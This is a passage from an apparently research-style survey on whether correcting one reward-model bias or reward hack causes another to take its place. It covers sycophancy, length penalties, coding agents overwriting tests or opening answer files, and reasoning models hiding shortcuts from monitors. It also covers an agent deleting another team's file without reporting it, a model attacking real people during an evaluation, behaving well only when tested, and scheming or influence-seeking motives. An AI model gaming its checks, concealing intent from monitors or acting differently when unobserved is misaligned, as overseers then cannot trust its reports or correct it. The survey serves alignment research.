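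All the rows in the table have the same reward, correction and audit set, and differ only in the starting model. Any score computed on the audit set is therefore identical in every row, including ranking accuracy, the measured reliance on each bias and even the true quality of each audited response. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that no such score can distinguish successful removal from substitution or overcorrection. Adding more responses or more kinds of test to the audit set does not help, because it would still lack information about how the features vary in the responses of the model that developers will train.

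Developers can get that information by drawing the audit set from the starting model. If they know β, they can reweight those responses to estimate what the trained model would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting model rarely gives. The theorem also shows only that audit scores can mislead, not how often they do.

Tests that check only which of two responses scores higher also miss changes in the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but the trained model then behaves as if β had doubled. Subtracting a bias usually changes the spread, so it can alter the outcome of training in ways these tests don't detect.

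A second theorem describes a comparison that is enough to tell the possible outcomes apart. Developers train one model on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then compare their responses on true quality and on every unwanted feature in the list. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since these quantities define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a starting model from a different family. The same comparison works for direct preference optimisation.

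If quality falls while the other biases don't change, developers can repeat the correction at partial strength. If quality improves at a lower strength, they had subtracted too much. If no strength improves quality, the feature they subtracted carried information about quality, as agreement does when users are often right.

The comparison still covers only the features on the list. If training against sycophancy made an assistant more likely to invent references, and neither the list nor the measure of quality captured this, the training would appear to have succeeded. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to claim only that they found no substitution among the biases they measured. The comparison also uses averages, so it would miss a change that made some responses more confident and others less so. And it needs a measure of true quality, which is hard to obtain for the open-ended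 questions that developers rely on raters to judge.

### A length penalty that changed confidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by penalising length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on the scores of a strong reward model, minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word), and ran each setting four times:

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
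|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

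It is less clear whether pressure moved from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty encourages a model to drop them however the reward model scores them. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, and we cannot tell the two effects apart from the four numbers. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model gave lower scores to verbose answers to maths problems, although its scores rose with length on a broader set of responses. On some questions, the penalty may therefore have strengthened a bias against long answers instead of removing a bias towards them.

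The experiment shows that a correction can look successful and still do harm. Responses became shorter, as intended, and the harm was not visible in the multiple-choice score. It appeared only in the free-form questions and the measure of confidence.

### What earlier work measured

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve reported that the trained model improved but did not track a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained model's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment.

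One of the methods they retested estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the resulting curve. When the researchers pooled responses to all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares responses to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses to general prompts after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. All five favoured longer responses to maths problems. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring response to each maths problem became 3.6 points less accurate.

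The researchers also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 replies from eight language models. The models were replying to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the sample included only posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers separately asked for a yes-or-no verdict, it was not reliably linked to length.

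A link of this kind works in both directions, according to the formula for Δⱼ, so a penalty on length should make endorsements more common, and removing a reward for endorsement should make replies longer. The length experiment found no significant increase in sycophancy, but it measured how often the model changed its answer, not how often it sided with someone who behaved badly. Nobody appears to have tested the other prediction by training against sycophancy and measuring length.

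Other evidence suggests that sycophancy and style can vary fairly independently. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a language model rewrite neutral responses in steps to make them more or less sycophantic. Another model's ratings of sycophancy rose steeply across the seven levels, while politeness, hedging and length changed only modestly. An assistant could therefore become less sycophantic without sounding very different. However, the model was asked to make these rewrites, and a model in training may make whichever change earns more reward.

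### Experiments that target sycophancy itself

None of the main experiments that trained a model against sycophancy shows another bias replacing it. Most measured little besides sycophancy and general ability after training, so they could easily have missed one.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* reports two attempts to reduce sycophancy. The first targeted flattery in answers about physics, which preference training on a public dataset had increased in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's best intervention reduced this flattery on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. The second attempt targeted sycophancy in general, which was already high before preference training and changed only slightly during it. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward returned sycophancy to roughly its level before preference training. Giving the score more weight lowered accuracy on general benchmarks without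 reducing sycophancy further. The researchers suggest that the preference data contained too little clear sycophancy for the method to work on.

They measured side effects by benchmark accuracy, which would not detect a change in tone or length. In their formatting experiment, discouraging one habit usually reduced the others instead of increasing them. This fits the formula for Δⱼ, because habits that tend to occur together should also decline together.

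Fel and colleagues studied a case in which the sycophancy was hard to find in the training data. Preference training made the open model OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an answer when the user objected. Yet a language model that read the training pairs judged fewer than 1% of them to be sycophantic, and more of the sycophantic responses were rejected than preferred. One explanation is that most of the preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic when users challenge it. Training on this contrast may teach a model to resemble the large one in general, including in ways that no single response shows.

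Sycophancy is a difficult case for methods that work through the data. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly. Reward shaping and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything. Fel and colleagues suggest that these methods need some visible trace of the behaviour to act on.

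A reliance penalty worked better. When applied to the model's preference for the winning response over the losing one, it kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training, and the model still gained nearly all of the usual benchmark improvement. It worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The successful version multiplied the score's sensitivity to sycophancy by the strength of sycophancy in the activations, while several other versions failed. Preventative steering gave intermediate results.

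Fel and colleagues measured side effects by average accuracy on six benchmarks and by whether probes could still detect sycophancy. The original probe became somewhat less accurate, but a newly trained one detected sycophancy perfectly, so the penalty had not erased the concept. Neither measure would show whether the model had become wordier or more confident. This is worth testing because the large and small models that wrote the responses presumably differ in many other features, and the penalty acts only on sycophancy.

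A small experiment with the model Qwen3-8B did check for one side effect. Users proposed answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and the model learned to praise them. In training the users were always right, so praising a user and praising a correct answer earned the same result. In the test the researchers also included users who were wrong. They compared inoculation prompting with a form of repair training, in which the model that had already become sycophantic learned to write reflections on what should matter in such a conversation:

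| Training | Agrees with users who are wrong | Disputes users who are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.2% | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 5.2% | 14.7% |
| Repair training | 1.8% | 54.3% |

Before any of this training, the model disputed 13.2% of correct answers. Repair training made it inclined to dispute whatever a user proposed, yet a test with only mistaken users would have ranked that training first. Of these experiments, this result comes closest to showing that training replaced sycophancy with a bias towards another feature, but it fits overcorrection better. The model was still responding to the user's answer and had shifted too far towards disagreement. The reward q − 0.3a overcorrects in much the same way.

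However, the repair was harder to undo. In a separate test, an instruction to always agree with the user raised agreement with wrong answers to 97.4% in the inoculated model and 37.4% in the repaired one. The experiment used one model, one training run for each method and one kind of arithmetic problem, so these differences may be larger or smaller in other settings.

### Treating several biases at once

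Developers could try to prevent substitution by correcting for many biases together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, did this with a method for training reward models called PRISM. They measured length and variety of vocabulary directly and had GPT-4o rate each response for other features, including sycophancy. PRISM then changes the training of the reward model in two ways. It gives more influence to pairs whose two responses are alike in the measured features, since those features cannot explain the rater's choice there. It also adds a penalty,

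λ · Σⱼ corr(r, φⱼ)²,

which grows with the correlation between the reward r and each feature φⱼ across a batch of examples.

An ordinary reward model's scores on RM-Bench, a fixed set of test responses, correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero. PRISM's average accuracy was 71.0%, slightly higher than the 70.1% of the next best reward model in the comparison. So correcting for several biases at once need not make a reward model less accurate, and in this test none of the three biases grew as the others shrank.

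But a reward can still depend on a feature when its correlation with that feature is zero. If better responses agree with the user slightly more often, a reward based only on quality will correlate with agreement. To bring that correlation to zero, the reward must penalize agreement, which again produces q − 0.3a in the earlier example. PRISM's choice of features adds to this risk because the ratings it treated as shortcuts included helpfulness, which developers would normally want a reward to follow.

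RM-Bench is also a fixed audit set, so by the first theorem of Lamparth and colleagues, its scores cannot establish what happens in training. Ye and colleagues also trained assistants with PRISM's scores. These assistants won more comparisons than assistants based on three other reward models, and their responses were of moderate length. But Ye and colleagues compared only win rate and length, so their results don't show whether the assistants became less sycophantic.

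## Does blocking one form of reward hacking stop the others?

A coding model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem, but it can also replace the tests with ones that always pass, open a file that contains the expected answers, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the right outputs only for them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the grader, which reduces a complicated goal to one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can then earn the same reward.

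An environment can contain several loopholes, a model can use one loophole by several methods, and several motives could lead a model to use it. A fix at any of these levels can leave alternatives in place:

| Level | What a fix might remove | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes | The chance to overwrite the tests | A readable file with the answers |
| Methods | Shortcuts that the model discusses in its reasoning | The same shortcuts, taken without comment |
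| Motives | A motive that shows itself in tests | A motive that earns as much reward and avoids notice |

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

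The table gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. The OpenAI and Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
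| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some developers have evidently made cheating rare in these scenarios, but averages across scenarios don't show whether fixing one hack made another more common. An average of 4% could mean that a model always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheated 4% of the time in each. To find out, developers would need to compare the rate for each scenario before and after a particular fix.

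Such figures also omit cheating that nobody detects. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

### Blocking a single loophole

A 2025 benchmark compared ways to stop a model from learning one reward hack. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The grader called a function named run_tests(), so a program could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

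Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, 79% of its programs passed only the tests it had written, and another 14% solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. When the researchers closed the loophole before training, the model hacked about 0% of the time.

They then left the loophole open and used a monitor to flag hacks. In some runs they lowered the reward for flagged responses, and in others they dropped those responses from training. They trained three models for each combination:

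| Monitor | Lowering the reward | Dropping the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which responses were hacks | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0% hacking | One of three models learned to hack |
| Another language model as judge | Hacking largely prevented | Two of three models learned to hack |

Even with a perfect monitor, removing every hack from the training data did not fully prevent hacking. Programs that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests did not count as hacks, so they stayed in the data and earned full reward. The model overwrote tests more often, and hacking slowly increased too. Penalizing hacks worked better because it pushed the model away from them instead of only withholding examples.

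A monitor's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how well it kept a model from learning to hack. The probe was right 80% of the time, yet no model trained with its penalty learned to hack. When the researchers added errors to the perfect monitor so that it was right 90% of the time, one of the three models learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The judge was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. It also flagged many honest programs, so the models trained with it learned less about programming.

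Results with inoculation prompting ranged from little hacking in some runs to almost complete adoption in others. Across all the methods, most runs ended either with no hacking or with a rate of 40% to 60%, so developers who trained only one model could easily have misjudged a method.

The perfect monitor ran each program on the real tests, so it could detect a hack no matter how the model wrote its replacement tests. Developers rarely have such a monitor, because if they had the real tests, they would normally use them as the reward. The environment had only one known loophole, so the experiment could not show whether a model would switch to another when the first was blocked.

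Models trained with the perfect monitor became better programmers than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of other hacks. One explanation they consider is that the models without the loophole also tried to tamper with their evaluation, using function names that had no effect. Such attempts would be hard to find because a model could use any name.

### A task with two shortcuts

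Fel and colleagues tried to block one shortcut in a task that contained two. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held its exact value. However, the target was also always the lowest number in the range. A correct answer on attempt n earned

0.8 + 0.2/n,

so success on the first attempt earned 1 and success on the second earned 0.9. A model could reliably succeed at once by opening the file or by learning the pattern.

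With ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a score from the reward when the model's activations indicated that it was about to cheat. Within about ten updates, the model had nearly stopped opening the file, and it eventually solved 96% to 98% of the problems without doing so. Dropping the runs that opened the file worked for only one of three models, and this method was also weak on the coding benchmark.

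Fel and colleagues call a solution honest if the model did not open the file. This includes solutions that relied on the target always being the lowest number, so the model may have replaced one shortcut with another. No rule forbade using this pattern, and developers might not object to it. But a model that relied on it would do worse if the target could be anywhere in the range. Testing the model with such targets would show how many of the honest solutions depended on the pattern.

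The researchers also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the solution. None of the models had trained on chess:

| Training on the number task | Opens the file in chess | Solves the puzzle without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1% |
| With the penalty | At most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

So both the hack and its suppression carried over to a new task. One version of the penalty used examples of cheating on ordinary software problems, which had nothing to do with forbidden files, and it apparently suppressed peeking too. The model may therefore represent different hacks in a similar way, and one penalty might then cover several loopholes. The chess test can't confirm this, because its loophole was the same type as the one in training. A model that has learned not to open forbidden files might still overwrite its tests.

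### Closing one loophole and retraining

Researchers could measure substitution directly by putting several known loopholes in one environment, closing the one a model uses, retraining the model and recording which others it adopts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a set of coding and command-line tasks containing planted hacks that a program can detect automatically. Efroni uses it to test whether warning a model about known hacks also prevents hacks the warning doesn't mention. The interventions are prompts, so they test how a finished model responds to warnings, not what it would learn if developers closed a loophole and trained it again.

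In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a hack before training can reward it. If a hack appears in a share q of the responses and each training step uses N responses, the first example takes about

1 / (qN)

steps on average. With 256 responses per step, a hack that appears in 0.09% of responses turns up after about four steps. One that appears once in 100,000 responses takes about 390 steps, and there is a 60% chance that a run of 200 steps never produces it. Developers who closed the common loophole and retrained for 200 steps would then probably see no replacement, although a longer run could find one.

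A model that has learned one hack may also be more likely to try others, which increases q. In the chess test, models that had learned to open the file in the number task opened it far more often than the original model. Retraining from a version that never learned the first hack may therefore be safer than correcting the model that did.

An experiment on groups of agents suggests the same, although it involved no training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed agents a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, since most agents still copied it. Agents can also learn how to cheat from a record that explains why another agent's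 submission failed.

A drop in reward hacking can also coincide with a rise in another unwanted behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that training models to agree with themselves generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. They measured the two behaviours in separate models, so this doesn't show that one replaced the other.

### How reliable a cue must be

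A model can adopt a shortcut even if it works only some of the time. *Spurious Tool Use* measured how often a cue has to match the right action before an agent comes to rely on it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for a Python program. They added an irrelevant instruction about how to format the answer, and varied how often it accompanied a factual question. They then added the same instruction to new mathematics problems and counted the unnecessary searches:

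| Cue accompanies a factual question | Extra searches on harder problems (percentage points) | Extra searches on easier problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears between 80% and 70%. But in Alavi's linear model, a cue that is right 70% of the time still has a salience of 0.85. If agents generally ignore cues below some threshold, developers would only have to make each cue unreliable enough to fall below it, rather than randomise it completely.

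The evidence for a threshold comes from one cue, with one 30-step training run at each level. Because the cue was tested alone, the evidence does not show whether an agent would learn to combine several weak cues into a strong one.

A tag's reliability was also not enough by itself to cause much unnecessary tool use. Among tags that always accompanied factual questions, one that looked like a reference to a web index raised unnecessary searches by up to 39.2 points, while those that suggested programming raised them by at most 3.5 points. When the researchers attached programming tags to the mathematics problems instead, the agent did not learn to run unnecessary Python programs in response.

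The researchers suggest that an agent must first learn to use a tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. A cue that is harmless early in training could therefore become a problem once the agent improves at the task that the cue accompanies.

The remedy used another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducted 0.5 points of reward for each unnecessary one, so nobody had to identify the cue. Extra searches fell to about zero for all three cues that had caused them. Penalising a behaviour can cover many cues at once if they all lead to it, so it is less vulnerable to substitution than randomising one cue at a time. It won't help with a cue that changes the agent's behaviour in a way the judge does not check.

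### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A model can take a shortcut with or without mentioning it in this reasoning. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions the shortcut, they make it less rewarding to take the shortcut openly, but the model is still rewarded for taking it silently.

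In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read a coding agent's reasoning, and penalised the agent in training when that reasoning revealed an intent to cheat. Under strong optimisation pressure, the agent learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against applying such pressure to written reasoning.

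*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

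Silent shortcuts would become somewhat more common even if the model learned nothing about hiding them. Suppose a model solves a problem properly 50% of the time, takes an open shortcut 40% of the time and takes a silent one 10% of the time. The formula for the best possible model under a penalty for drifting from its original behavior implies that a very large penalty on open shortcuts removes them and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged. Proper solutions then rise to 83% and silent shortcuts to 17%, while shortcuts overall fall from 50% to 17%.

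Developers can also measure the ratio of silent shortcuts to proper solutions. If it rises, the penalty has done more than remove the shortcuts that the model mentions openly. This would happen if the model learned to take its old shortcuts without mentioning them. To measure the ratio, developers need an independent way to detect shortcuts, such as running a program on tests that weren't used in training.

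Monitors that do not depend on the written reasoning can lose accuracy too. In the coding benchmark, monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy during runs in which the model learned to hack, though there were too few such runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors. When Fel and colleagues let training change the activations that their probe read, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, even though the model had stopped opening the file. A new probe was 97% to 98% accurate, so the activations still contained the information.

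### Motives behind the same hack

Motives affect what a model does when it meets a loophole that training did not cover. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. If one loophole closes, it has a reason to look for another, unlike a model that has only learned the habit of overwriting `run_tests()`.

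Some experiments can distinguish these explanations. According to *why do models task game*, whether the model DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A fixed habit would not respond to such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies a similar idea to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. Its hypothesis is that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. If so, later versions should respond more strongly to beliefs about the grader.

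The claim that selecting against one motive favours another is based on argument rather than measurement. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen, starts by noting that reward-seeking is only one of several simple motives that do well in training. An *influence-seeker*, for example, aims to be the model that developers keep and deploy. A *schemer* has the same aim, but only as a means to a long-term goal.

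These motives could come apart in what the essay calls an honest test. Developers give a model control over its own training in an isolated system, tell it truthfully that they have done so, and watch what it does. If the model believes them, it might act as follows:

| What the model wants | What it does in the test |
|---|---|
| To do what the developers intend | Leaves the reward alone |
| Reward in the current task | Sets its reward to the maximum |
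| To remain in use | Leaves the reward alone, because taking it could lead developers to replace the model |
| A long-term goal that requires influence | Leaves the reward alone, for the same reason |

The test identifies the reward-seeker, but the other three models behave identically. If developers respond by training until the model passes, they might get one with the intended motive, but they might also get an influence-seeker, a schemer or a reward-seeker that no longer believes the test is honest. According to the essay, competition will probably add to the risk, because a developer who keeps finding misbehaviour has to deploy a visibly flawed model, train against the warning signs or fall behind.

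Suppose that 60% of training runs produce a model with the intended motive, 30% a reward-seeker and 10% an influence-seeker, and that a test catches 90% of the reward-seekers but no other models. If developers discard every model that fails and train again, 82% of the models that pass will have the intended motive and 14% will be influence-seekers. The test helps, but most of the unwanted models that remain are influence-seekers, which it cannot detect.

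If developers instead retrain the models that fail, the result depends on which motive those models acquire. If they all acquire the intended motive, 87% of the final models have it. If they all become influence-seekers, the share with the intended motive stays at 60% and the share of influence-seekers rises to 37%. Nobody has measured which outcome is closer to that of real training.

Redwood Research does not consider the worse outcome inevitable. Training may produce a mixture of habits instead of a single motive, and techniques such as inoculation prompting may let a model with good motives earn nearly as much reward as a model that seeks reward. Redwood Research advises developers to keep some tests out of training and to investigate why an intervention improved the results. Holding tests back is not enough alone, because other changes to training could also make a model better at avoiding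 detection.

### Whether the number of motives matters

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a *counting argument* for expecting models to scheme, meaning that they perform well in training to avoid changes to their goals and gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while motives that lead to good performance without scheming have to be more specific. More kinds of schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so without other information we should expect training to find a schemer. Carlsmith gives some weight to a looser version of this argument and put the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed models trained with the methods of the time.

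Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. Far more functions fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. If all the functions that fit the training examples were equally likely to result from training, networks would almost never work on new data, but they often do. The number of motives that fit training therefore does not determine how likely each one is.

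The reply refutes the simple counting argument, but it does not show that training prefers the intended motive. The network in the stars and moons example also generalised consistently, but by location instead of shape. The chance of a schemer depends on the total weight that training gives to each kind of motive. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming motives, each with a weight of 1. If the alternatives have a total weight of 5,000, the chance of a schemer is 17%. If their total weight is 100, the chance is 91%, even though the number of scheming motives is the same.

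One argument about these weights in Mallen's essay supports the intended outcome less than it might seem to. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its long-term goal. Training never requires this step, so the step may fade. But a schemer that lost it could go on seeking influence for its own sake. There would then be fewer schemers, and a motive that the honest test also fails to detect would become more common.

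## Can training exclude behaving well only when tested?

Developers can write examples in which agreement or a confident tone misleads, but they can't always make a training session look like real use. An assistant that answers carefully only when it sees signs of a test is therefore harder to correct than one that flatters.

### Two strategies with the same reward

If a model recognises every training session and every test, the strategies "behave as intended" and "behave as intended only when tested" choose the same outputs there and earn the same reward. Rewards from those sessions therefore can't favour one strategy over the other, however accurate the grader is. More varied environments can rule out other unwanted signals, but they don't help here if the model recognises all of them.

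Behaving well only when tested can fit training as well as always behaving well does. As with other motives, an equal fit does not establish which strategy training produces. Training may be less likely to produce the conditional strategy because it requires the extra step of checking for a test.

Real models misjudge their situation, which weakens the argument. This is what a model with the conditional strategy does:

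| | The model thinks it is a test | The model thinks it is real use |
|---|---|---|
| Training or test | Behaves as intended and earns full reward | Misbehaves, and training can penalise it |
| Real use | Behaves as intended by mistake | Misbehaves, and no reward corrects it |

Training can act only on the top right cell, where the model mistakes a training session for real use. If this happens in a share q of training sessions, and the model loses a reward of d each time by misbehaving, the intended strategy earns q · d more per session on average. With q = 5% and d = 1, the advantage is only 0.05, but training can act on it over many thousands of sessions.

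The model can close this gap by giving up the conditional strategy, by getting better at recognising tests, or by misbehaving only when it is nearly certain that the situation is real. If it waits until it is 99% sure, and its confidence is well calibrated, at most 1% of the sessions in which it misbehaves will be training or tests, so developers would rarely see an example to penalise.

Mistaking something real for a test can cause harm, though the bottom left cell might suggest otherwise. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked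 in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore explains only part of its behaviour.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Either could explain good behaviour in a test that a model recognises.

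### Many cues can reveal a test

A single reliable sign of a test is enough to make always behaving well and behaving well only when tested equivalent in training. Tests usually have several such signs, which is a separate redundancy. Developers who want a test to pass for real use therefore have to remove enough signs that the remaining ones no longer reveal it.

Say that a tenth of a model's sessions are tests and that five independent cues are each four times as common in tests as in real use. When all five are present, the odds of a test are 4⁵ to 9, or 99%. If developers make some of the cues equally common in both settings, the probability falls slowly at first:

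| Informative cues left | Probability of a test |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0 | 10% |

Removing two of the five cues would hardly change the behaviour of a model that acts on its best guess, much as single edits hardly changed the answers in Alavi's experiment with eight cues.

Cues also differ in how easily developers can remove them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish cues in the environment, such as an implausible user or a tool that returns fake-looking results, from cues in the task. They built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by studying the requests the real program sends. They then took ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation, which changed the environment but kept the tasks the same.

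Most models did worse than chance when shown one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models did far better when the simulated task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research. In explaining their answers, they often said that the situation was more sensitive and the stakes higher than in the real transcripts.

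So environment cues can be removed one by one, at least for these models, and better simulation is a reasonable way to do it. But the task cue remains, and it was enough to make the models suspect a test. Developers can't remove it, because a sabotage test has to contain an opportunity for sabotage. They might be able to make it a weaker sign of a test, though. If models encounter equally sensitive tasks in real use, they will be suspicious there too, and as Souly and colleagues point out, the test then remains a fair sample of real behaviour.

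The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught.

Another way to reduce both kinds of cue is to start from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* builds tests for a new model from de-identified conversations with a recently deployed one, so the tasks and the users' messages are real. Situations that are rare in ordinary use, including some that developers worry about most, will presumably be rare in these tests too.

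### From format to context

The cues a model uses also depend on its size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as evaluation or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the prompt, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as made-up websites. In the models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was meant to test.

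A model's stated reasons may not be the ones it uses, so the researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict. In the small model Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, they accounted for about 45%, which suggests the evidence was spread more widely across the prompt.

They then tried to make the models classify 200 test-like prompts as real use. One method rewrote the prompts to remove telltale wording. The other, steering, shifted the model's activations away from the direction associated with evaluation. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed:

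| Model | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |

In the two smallest Gemma models, using both methods together changed more verdicts than the total from using each separately. The verdicts on some prompts must therefore have changed only when the researchers used both, as would be expected if either source of evidence was enough alone.

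This trend is discouraging for attempts to remove cues one at a time. Developers can delete a multiple-choice format, but if a model infers a prompt's purpose from its whole content, there is no single phrase to delete. The trend is not smooth, though, since rewriting worked less well on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma than on the 4-billion one. All six models are also far smaller than current frontier models, and the experiment measured only their answers to questions about their situation, not whether they behaved differently.

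### Recognition that goes unmentioned

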